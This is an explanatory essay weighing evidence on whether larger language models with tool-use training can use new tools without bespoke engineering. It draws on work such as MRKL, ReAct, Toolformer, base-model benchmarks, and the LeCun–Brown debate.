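# Will Scaling and Tool-Use Training Be Enough for Language Models to Use Tools? The Evidence and the Forecasts

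## How a tool call works, and what the forecast claims

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. On its own, it cannot check the weather in Paris or send an email it has drafted. Tool use makes both possible. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format, and software outside the model carries it out and returns the result as further text. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, and describes tools as collecting information, changing something in the world, carrying out a computation, or doing more than one of these.

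Language models now use calculators, search engines, command lines and desktops. Researchers have long disagreed about where this skill would come from. One forecast is that larger models with broad training in tool use will handle new tools without further human design work. Its opponents expect reliable tool use to keep depending on hand-built parts.

### A GPT-3 with a calculator

In 2022 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted *Will more AI systems be trained to make use of preexisting computational tools?* The post asked about the prospects for something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that could query a calculator "rather than having to figure out addition from scratch". The user saw reasons to expect either answer. The big advances of the time came from training one large network on a complex problem, but Eric Drexler's work on AI services suggested to the user that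 the first systems for complex tasks would use existing tools, as prototype self-driving cars did with specialised vision and control software.

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier work of this kind through WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence; LaMDA, a dialogue model with a calculator and a translator; and TALM, which trained smaller models to write tool calls.

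The post based its case for large general networks on the "bitter lesson", Sutton's (2019) conclusion from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his chess example, researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program built on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go some 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that its benefits later plateau and it gets in the way.

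It is unclear how the lesson applies to calculators. Sutton objects to knowledge that designers build into the agent, and a calculator stays outside it, so the lesson bears more directly on hand-written rules for when to use the calculator and what to do with its answer. On that reading, it favours a general model that learns to use whatever tools it meets. A broader reading could count the calculator itself as built-in human knowledge and favour letting the network learn arithmetic. The lesson is also hard to test on any given date, because Sutton would expect some hand-built systems to lead for a year or two.

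### How models learn

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the earlier ones. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, appends it and repeats the process. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens) over the text. The lower the probability the model assigned to a token, the more that token adds to the loss.

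Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations with a tool call in the right place. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. A check scores the attempts, for example by whether a program passes its tests, and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well.

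Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on these later stages, says models need training to learn tool use. In his account, fine-tuning on examples teaches the format of a call and basic tool choice. Preference training, which compares better and worse attempts, can improve a model's decision about whether to call a tool or answer directly. Reinforcement learning suits tasks with many steps, where only the outcome shows whether the calls helped.

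### One multiplication from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 362. Before the question reaches the model, the software around the model, called the harness, adds a description of the calculator tool to the prompt. The description contains the tool's name ("calculator"), a sentence on what it does, and the argument it takes, which here is an arithmetic expression. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, explains that these descriptions go into the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax that OpenAI has trained the model on.

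The model then writes something like `calculator("4817 * 362")`, token by token, as it writes everything else, and stops. The harness recognises the format, extracts the expression and passes it to an ordinary calculator program, which does the multiplication and returns 1743754. The harness appends that number to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model: tool description, question, call and result. The model continues from there and writes that the answer is 1,743,754. If it had written a second call instead, the harness would have run that too, and repeated the process until the model replied without a call.

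Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Claude receives the tool's description and output but not the code behind it. Lambert notes that developers usually leave the tool's output out of the loss during training, so the model learns to write the call but gets no practice in predicting results such as 1743754.

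In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small open models without a calculator on 1,000 products of this size, three digits by four, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% of them right. Across all the products tested, the wrong answers from another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average, so they look plausible.

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested larger models and measured a problem's difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. For 4,817 × 362, that is 7 × 7 = 49. Accuracy fell sharply as this score rose and was often near zero above 100, although the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time.

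Writing out the working can make a model much more accurate at arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of a set of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. So a strong model of 2025 could often reach the right answer by writing out long intermediate steps, though with a calculator it would need only one short call.

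### Six skills

Tool use involves at least six abilities: deciding whether to call a tool, choosing which one, filling in its arguments, reading the result, recovering from errors, and continuing over many steps.

Whether a model should call a tool depends on what it can do unaided. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated settings around three questions: whether the model can compute the answer, whether it has the fact stored, and whether it can follow a procedure without making mistakes. Open models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks chosen because most models can solve them directly. Prompts that discouraged calls also suppressed necessary ones. Yet a simple classifier, given the model's internal state before it wrote anything, separated tasks that needed a tool from those that did not, scoring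 0.89 to 0.96 across six models (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The models failed to use information already present in their internal state, which looks more like a gap in training than a lack of size.

Models also sometimes fail to use a tool when it would help. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add numbers of up to 100 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

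Choosing the right tool becomes hard when a model has hundreds available. OpenAI advises programmers to aim for fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, and offers a search function for finding the rest. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse with more than 300 tools to choose from. The newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly handled that many, so the weakness shrank from one generation of models to the next.

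When a user leaves out information that an argument needs, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking, according to evidence cited in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers. Malformed arguments have become a smaller problem. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports that errors of meaning, such as choosing the wrong tool or making a redundant call, now outnumber errors of form.

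To read a tool's result, a model may only need to copy a number, or it may need to find one field in pages of output. *FAMA* (2026) treats failure at the second task as a separate failure type, in which the tool has returned the needed fact but the model continues as if it had not.

The right response to an error depends on its cause. The model should try again after a timeout, switch to a different tool if a service is dead, and stop if no route remains. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several recent benchmarks that inject such failures, some with an error message and some without. *ComplexMCP* reports that GPT-5 was notably prone to abandon a task after a temporary fault.

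Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a model completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than this formula implies, and one that builds on an unnoticed mistake may do worse. Albayaydh and colleagues find that models have become good at picking a function in a single turn, but that performance drops when a task runs over many turns, and that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole. The papers they review go back to 2023 and cover many superseded models, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

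### Three claims

The scale-only claim is that larger models trained on ordinary text will use tools without tool-use training, meaning training on data that contain tool calls and their results. Its background is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, which argues that a small network predicts sums by memorising them. But with enough varied text, memorising every instance is harder than representing the rule, and the simplest model that predicts the text "just is arithmetic". One can extend this argument to tools. The web is full of manuals, code and logs in which a command precedes its output, and a good enough predictor of such text should be able to write the command and interpret the output.

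Bie and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will fix addition, because every model they tested without code execution made many mistakes on long numbers. This is evidence against the essay's optimism about arithmetic, but it has little bearing on the claim about tools, because a model that adds badly may still call a calculator well. Better evidence against the claim about tools would be a series of increasingly large models, pretrained only, that got no better at using a tool from its description, or a small model with tool-use training that beat a much larger one without it. Developers do train their commercial models on tool calls, but that shows only that they find the training worth the money.

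The scale-plus-training claim is the actual forecast. It says that larger models with broad tool-use training will use new tools without bespoke engineering, meaning human design work specific to a tool or task. The natural test uses held-out tools, which were absent from training. It would be evidence against the claim if models did well on familiar tools but badly on held-out ones, and this gap persisted as models grew and their training became more varied.

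Anthropic's guide contains evidence for both sides. For a handful of common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with one exact tool format. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job, so training on a particular tool still helps, although the guide doesn't quantify the advantage. But the guide also states that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves. Customers evidently find these calls good enough to pay for, though traffic doesn't measure how often the calls succeed.

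The engineering claim is that reliable tool use will keep depending on dedicated architecture, in which components other than the language model choose or plan the calls, or on other custom engineering. It would count against the claim if a model in a generic harness, often just a command line, matched tailored systems on tools that were not in its training. Because the claim is about whether this dependence will last, a trend matters more than one such result. If tailoring adds less with each generation of models, the claim is failing even while tailoring still helps.

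None of the three claims states what success rate counts as "using tools". Lambert describes pass^k, which measures whether a model succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, it succeeds on all eight attempts only 43% of the time. Someone who wants a useful assistant and someone who wants an unattended payments system can disagree about whether that model fulfills the forecast.

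### Four things "bespoke engineering" can mean

The larger source of disagreement is the phrase "bespoke engineering", because the human work can go into four different places.

| Where the work goes | For the calculator | An actual case |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A separate program spots sums and routes them to the calculator | Retrieval models that shortlist tools for the language model, described by Wang and colleagues |
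| Per-tool data | Developers fine-tune the model on thousands of calculator calls | The shell and file-editing formats that Anthropic trains into Claude |
| Per-tool environments | Developers build a set of sums with an automatic checker and run reinforcement learning on it | No calculator needed its own, but Sun and colleagues built 18 small settings to study and steer the decision to call |
| Harness | Programmers write retry rules and tidy the calculator's output | OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run in sequence |

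For the shell tool in the second row, one model chooses and writes the commands, with no separate planner, so a person who took the forecast to be about architecture will say it came true. A person who took it to be about per-tool data will say it failed, citing the thousands of training runs in one exact format. Both have their facts right. A third person might object that a shell is hardly one tool, since it can start almost any program, and that developers who do the work once for the shell have done it for thousands of tools they never considered.

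That objection suggests measuring how much extra human work each new tool requires, which is fairer than measuring the total amount of engineering. Somebody always has to describe a new tool, and OpenAI's guide recommends checking whether an intern could use it from the description alone. A human colleague would need a description too, so it seems unreasonable to count that work against the forecast. Having to create new training data, a new environment or a new set of control rules for each tool would count against it.

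## Dedicated architecture: modules, routers and planners outside the model

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from AI21 Labs, made the fullest early case for building tool use out of separate parts, with the language model as one component among several. MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, and is pronounced "miracle".

A MRKL system has modules, called experts, and a router, a neural network that sends each query to the expert best suited to it. An expert can be another neural network or an ordinary program, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. Given 4,817 × 362, the router picks the calculator, extracts the numbers and the operation from the text, and passes them on. The calculator's output can be the final answer or the input to another expert. If no expert fits, the query goes to a general-purpose language model. AI21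 built a version called Jurassic-X around its own model, Jurassic-1.

Karpas and colleagues didn't expect larger models to make this design unnecessary. A trained model has no access to facts that change, such as exchange rates, or private ones, such as a company's client list. They also thought neural networks were poorly suited to some kinds of calculation. GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 could add two-digit numbers but confidently gave nonsensical answers for four-digit ones. They predicted that larger models and more data would improve the results but never make them as robust as a 1970s pocket calculator's.

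Their remaining reason was that new skills were hard to add to a language model. Fine-tuning a model for one task made it less versatile. Training it on a hundred tasks at once worked better, but adding another task later meant retraining on the whole set, or the model would lose what it had learned. In a MRKL system, engineers add an expert and retrain only the router.

Changing facts, private facts and unreliable arithmetic are reasons to put tools outside the network. They are not reasons to have a separate router decide when to call those tools, since a language model could write the calls itself. Only the cost of retraining supports using a router, and that cost depends on how models take on new tasks. For example, a model that can use a calculator from a description in its prompt needs no retraining.

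### What the calculator experiments tested

Karpas and colleagues tested how well a language model extracts the arguments to pass to a module, and left the earlier step of choosing the module for another discussion. They prompt-tuned a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters, which meant leaving the model unchanged and training ten extra tokens that go in front of every question. A calculator did all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from the model passing it the wrong numbers or operations.

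| Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit additions | Nine-digit additions | 100% |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| Additions | Multiplications | 97% |
| Additions | Divisions | 47.7% |
| Single operations | A sum that contains a product | 1% |

Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit addition problems right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. So the calculator solved the problem of long numbers, and the remaining errors came from the language of the questions. The 1% in the last row is for questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8", although the model handled most other two-step questions well after the same training.

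The researchers also tried putting ten worked examples in the model's prompt instead of any training. This worked as well as prompt tuning for additions written in digits. For nine-digit numbers written as words, the model got none right with the examples, compared with 98% with prompt tuning.

The component that succeeded in these experiments was a language model lightly trained to write calculator calls. The results are therefore better evidence for tool-use training than for a router. Karpas and colleagues never compared their design with a single model that decides when to calculate. They also acknowledged that engineers have to train and test argument extraction separately for each module.

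More recently, *Factored Agents* (2025) argued that splitting the work between two models can do better than using one, because memorising how particular tools work competes with the ability to learn from the prompt. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. After fine-tuning for tool use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no worse on the chosen tests of learning from the prompt. The paper considers this unsurprising because that ability is much stronger in larger models.

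### A proof that facts belong outside the network

There is now a mathematical argument for handling factual recall with a tool outside the model. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorise facts in their weights with models that look them up in a database. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

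A fact in their setting consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". The limit on memorising comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. Suppose there are N people, and each attribute a has V(a) possible values. The number of ways to fill in the whole table is the product of all the V(a), raised to the power N. A type of model that can memorise any such table needs at least one form for each, and taking logarithms gives:

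P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ V(a)

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Each person in the experiments had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to about 31 bits per person. Earlier research suggests that language models store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model needs about 16 parameters per person, or 4 per fact. The small models that Houliston and colleagues trained from scratch needed about 8 parameters for each additional fact.

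Looking facts up avoids this limit. The proof describes a transformer, the standard type of language model, with at most eight blocks of layers. Asked "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it works as follows:

1. It matches the fixed phrases "Where was" and "born?" and so identifies the attribute as birthplace.
2. It writes the opening of a database query for a birthplace.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
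4. When the database returns "Germany", it copies that into the answer.

The size of this network depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people or possible values, so the network can stay the same as the database grows.

A proof that such a network exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer models with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised the answers even though they had a database, and did badly on new databases. Models trained on more facts learned the general rule for writing a query, which worked on new databases, and the number of parameters they needed levelled off. The scale-plus-training claim requires varied training to produce skills that carry over, and here it did, but only to new contents of the same tool.

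They then fine-tuned existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts made the models worse at choosing plausible endings for sentences, a rough test of general language ability, with the largest drop in the smaller models. Learning to query left this ability almost intact and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts. But querying made answers slower and training slightly unstable.

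By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters could hold around 250 billion such facts, so the limit is less restrictive for large models than it may sound. In practice, models have trouble recalling facts about obscure topics well before they reach that limit. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that, across 38 models, it depended on both model size and how well the training data covered a topic. Larger models mainly extended their recall to more obscure topics. Adding parameters also cannot give a model information that postdates its training, such as today's exchange rate.

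The proof doesn't cover calculators, because a model can learn the rule for multiplication without storing every product. GPT-5 scored high on multiplication when it reasoned at length, which suggests that Karpas and colleagues were too pessimistic about arithmetic inside the network.

The construction favours letting the language model make the call, since it writes the query itself, without a router. But the model never has to decide whether to look something up, because every question in that setting requires it. Some evidence also suggests that a model can be smaller if it only has to use a returned result than if it has to know the answer. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that shrinking a model by more than 30% significantly harmed its recall of facts, while a cut of 60–70% largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt.

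### LeCun's planner and Brown's reply

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, makes a more ambitious case for separate components. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes his design, which has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of a proposed action. A cost module scores the predicted outcome, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. A short-term memory keeps track of states, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. People design this layout, but training shapes most of what the modules do. Only the most basic costs are hard-wired, and there are no hand-written rules for each tool.

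In his lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) contrasts planners that predict the effects of their actions with agents built on language models, which in his view go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict its effect. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. LeCun's planner would predict the state of the computer afterwards, find that a later step needs one of the files, and search for another plan. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

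In a conversation with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun also argues that developers have to train language models for the situations they will meet, which is costly, and that there is always a long tail of situations the training didn't cover. He says a system with a good world model could work out what to do in a new situation by searching.

This argument is most persuasive for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. Developers usually leave tool outputs out of the training loss, which gives the argument some support, although models do see commands with their output in pretraining.

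LeCun doubts that language models can learn to predict the world mainly because nobody can usefully assign a probability to every possible next frame in video and sensor data. He grants in his slides that this kind of prediction "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences". Command lines, databases and most web services return text, so his argument is weaker for them than for robots. The planning demonstrations in the slides come from robotics and similar physical tasks, and none of them compares planning with language models on software tools.

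Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the opposing view in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 podcast interview. He thinks it is "pretty clear" that models develop a world model as they grow and that it improves with scale, so designers needn't build one explicitly. He added that he could be wrong. Brown's earlier view was closer to LeCun's. He used to think that an AI system needed an explicit model of the other players in a game, and he worked on Cicero, a 2022 system for the negotiation game Diplomacy in which a separate reasoning component steered a small language model. He now expects a sufficiently capable model to learn this implicitly. He cited no experiment that tests the point, so his view is the informed judgement of someone who has built the other kind of system.

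Brown and LeCun disagree mainly about which part of the system should look ahead. Brown noted that a robot can't take back an action that breaks something, and he had no objection to simulating the action first. For chess, he was happy to give the model a tool that checks whether a move is legal. On this view, a simulator is another tool that the language model decides when to call. In LeCun's design, a search procedure outside any language model chooses the action. A good test would compare the two approaches on tasks with unfamiliar tools and some irreversible steps.

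Some systems already fall between these positions. LeCun describes some in which a language model generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, and he says they are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, their success wouldn't count against his view of pure language models, but it wouldn't show that agents need his six modules either.

### Marcus and the code interpreter

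Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, makes a similar argument about tools. He favours neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A code interpreter is such a program, so Marcus argues that a language model that calls one is already neuro-symbolic, and that its success vindicates his view.

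It is fair to call a language model that runs Python neuro-symbolic. Karpas and colleagues used the term for MRKL in 2022 because it joined a language model to a calculator, and Python is a more powerful program than a calculator. The symbolic part also contributes a lot, as Gemini 2.5 Pro showed by doing better on long additions when it used code. The prediction that larger networks would make such programs pointless has so far been wrong.

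But Marcus's argument has little bearing on which part of the system learns to call tools. MRKL used a separate router and a current model writes its own calls, yet both are neuro-symbolic. Someone who believes scale and training will be enough can accept everything Marcus argues about the interpreter, because their claim is about how a model comes to use it. The interpreter even strengthens their case. Jurassic-X could only fill in numbers for a calculator that engineers had supplied, whereas a model with an interpreter can write a new procedure for each problem, so one general tool can replace many expert modules.

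Marcus would have a stronger case if people had to keep writing the rules for when to call a tool and how to check the result. The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act* describes a 2026 review that identifies the software around the model as the bottleneck for agents, and remarks that this probably pleases Marcus. But the article also reports that OpenAI trains models such as GPT-5-Codex on long coding sessions that match this software, so the explicit rules remain while the model increasingly learns to work with them.

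### The forecast that routers would disappear

In the June 2025 interview, Brown also predicted that routers that choose between language models "are going to eventually go away". Such a router might send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. He said OpenAI wanted a single model, which wouldn't need a router on top. He expected much of the harness to disappear too. He accepted that routers were useful at the time and said they might survive for choosing between different companies' models.

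Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5. In ChatGPT, it consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them, based partly on how hard the question was and whether it needed tools. OpenAI said it planned to merge these into one model. Programmers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API chose a model themselves and set how much it should reason.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, kept the automatic switching, but its fast model could also start reasoning on its own before answering a harder question, which was a step towards what Brown had described. In December, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and gave them the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. This removed a router without replacing it with a unified model, so it is weak support for the forecast.

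GPT-5's router doesn't refute Brown's prediction, which was about what will "eventually" happen and gave no date. But it shows that a company whose stated aim is to do without routers still found one worth building, probably because long reasoning costs more and most questions don't need it.

For tool use, what a router does matters more than whether a system has one. MRKL's router chose the tool and extracted its arguments, whereas GPT-5's router chose which language model would answer, and that model selected its tools and wrote the calls.

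## What size gives, and what training on example calls adds

If ordinary pretraining teaches models to choose tools and write their own calls, larger models should be better at it without further training. Otherwise, developers have to train models on examples of calls. The earliest experiments relied on pretraining, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Tools through a prompt alone

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model access to Wikipedia without changing the model. Their prompt contained up to six examples of someone answering a question in alternating steps: a thought in plain language, an action, and the text that the action returned. The model could search for a page and read its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

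The tool made little difference. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with the tool and 29.4% by reasoning alone. On FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, it scored 60.9% with the tool and 56.3% without. Letting the model fall back on one method when the other failed raised the best scores to 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER. Specialised systems trained on these datasets had reached 67.5% and 89.5%.

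Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures without the tool and none of the failures with it. But 47% of the failures with the tool were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to think of a better one. The examples had taught the model how to write a call, but it was still bad at recovering from errors.

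Prompting did much better in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a model given two examples and the best choice of prompt succeeded 71% of the time, while a system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task succeeded 37% of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a single example gave a success rate of 40%, compared with about 29% for trained systems and 60% for human experts. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in settings such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the test tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance, so the model seems to have relied heavily on imitation.

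Smaller models gained even less from prompting. At 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared on HotpotQA. After they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompted 540-billion one. On this benchmark, a few thousand example runs helped about as much as making the model eight times larger. That counts against the scale-only claim, although the models were trained and tested with the same tool.

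### How large a model must be to make a tool, and to use one

By 2023, GPT-4 could both write and use simple tools. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between two models. The tool maker received three solved examples of a task, wrote a Python function to solve it, and turned three more examples into tests. The tool user received the finished function with some sample calls, and only had to turn each new question into a call.

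GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo each tried five times to write a tool for each of six tasks. Both succeeded every time on sorting words, closing brackets and finding a number from its remainders. On the other three tasks (putting objects in order from clues, tracking objects that people swap, and scheduling a meeting), GPT-4 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tools often worked only on the examples it had seen. Neither model was good at repairing its tools, and error messages led to a successful correction only twice in the 60 attempts.

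Using a finished tool took less ability. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's functions to a range of models and measured how often each got the right answer:

| Task | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from remainders | 66.0% | 75.0% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0% | 23.2% | 59.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
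| Tracking swapped objects | 5.2% | 16.4% | 20.7% | 62.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Sorting words | 0.9% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 26.6% | 60.8% | 98.3% |
| Closing brackets | 9.9% | 9.1% | 18.1% | 16.4% | 35.8% | 92.2% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 3.0% | 11.6% | 6.5% | 11.6% | 58.2% | 79.7% |

The first four columns are versions of GPT-3 in order of size, up to davinci with 175 billion parameters. None of them was trained to follow instructions, so comparing them is close to a pure test of size. The largest beat the smallest on every task, which gives the scale-only claim some support.

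The table shows no single minimum size. To call the remainder function, a model only has to copy a few numbers from the question, and even ada usually managed it. To order objects, it has to translate each clue into a formal condition, and davinci got only 11.6% right. The two models on the right of the table did far better, but OpenAI had also trained them further, so their results can't be attributed to size.

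Models also don't always build a tool when they can. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a test in which models could find the parts of a tool and assemble it, overall success rose with size. But once they had the parts, strong models built the tool less often than weaker ones. Small models used the tools because they needed them, and large ones used them as a hedge. Models in between often gave up on the tool and attempted a task they couldn't do without it.

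### Base models and long tasks

Calling a ready-made function once is much easier than working through a long task. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, a model must fix real software faults by reading and editing files over many steps, and tests check the result.

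| Model | Base version | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0% | 38.8% |

This is the clearest evidence against the scale-only claim. By 2026, pretraining had produced models that could become excellent software agents, yet five of the six couldn't fix any faults when they started from the task description. The exception, Qwen, fixed 20.2%, which Yu and colleagues suspect reflects familiarity with the format of agent interactions rather than better coding. Some developers now include records of agents at work in pretraining, so a base model may already have had a form of tool-use training.

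The base models that scored zero on their own could sometimes make the decisive edit when a stronger model had done the earlier work. Yu and colleagues took successful runs by stronger models and found the step at which the program first passed its tests. They gave a base model everything before that step and let it continue. On one set of tasks, Nemotron Nano succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts for 13.1% of the prompts, Nemotron Super for 34.6% and Qwen for 46.9%. This help was substantial, since the stronger model had already investigated the fault and made many well-formed calls that the base model could copy.

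Scale alone is therefore enough for short calls with good examples in the prompt, but not for long tasks. Pretraining provides much of the knowledge that tool use requires, but models need further training to apply it reliably.

### How Toolformer made its own training data

Writing the examples for that training by hand is expensive. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, produce its own examples for five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. The method has four steps.

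1. **Sample candidate calls.** A prompt with a handful of examples asks the model to insert calls to one tool into ordinary web text. Software keeps the positions where the model gives a high probability to the marker that opens a call, and the model writes several possible calls at each.
2. **Execute them.** Software runs every call and records the result.
3. **Filter them.** A call survives only if its result makes the following text easier to predict.
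4. **Fine-tune.** The surviving calls go back into the text with their results, and the model trains on it by ordinary next-token prediction.

The third step replaces a human judge. It uses the loss from pretraining, restricted to the next few tokens after the call:

L = −Σ wₜ log p(token t | everything before it)

The weights wₜ add up to 1. They fall steadily from the first token to the fifth and are zero after that, so a call has to help with the text right next to it. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two other losses: one with no call at all, and one with the call but no result. The method keeps the call if

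L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose for each tool.

Suppose the text reads "The club sold 4,817 tickets at $362 each and took $1,743,754", and the model proposes two calls just before the final number, one to the calculator for 4817 × 362 and one to the calendar for today's date. The losses below are invented for illustration.

| | Calculator | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
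| Loss with no call | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss with the call but no result | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Loss with the call and its result (L⁺) | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| L⁻, the lower of the first two | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| L⁻ − L⁺ | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Decision if τ = 1 | Keep | Discard |

With these numbers, the calculator's result raises the average probability of the next tokens (a weighted geometric mean) from about 6% to 55%. The date hardly changes that probability. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a call alone can reveal what comes next. For example, a question that names the right person might help the model even if the tool returned nothing.

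In the real data, the filter mostly made sensible choices. The loss fell by 2.08 when a call looked up the length of the Nile just before the text stated it. A bad call, which divided 85 by 23 because the text mentioned "85 patients (23%)", slightly increased the loss. But a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned an irrelevant page about a song and still reduced the loss by 0.92. Schick and colleagues suggest that some noise may be useful because it teaches the model not to trust every result.

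### What the training achieved

Training on these examples improved GPT-J's answers. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original model got 7.5% right and Toolformer got 40.4%. With its tools switched off, Toolformer got 14.8%, so training on calls and their results seems to have improved its own arithmetic a little. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, got 14.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 did better, with 65.9% to Toolformer's 48.8%. Toolformer had only a simple search engine for these questions and couldn't rephrase a query that had failed.

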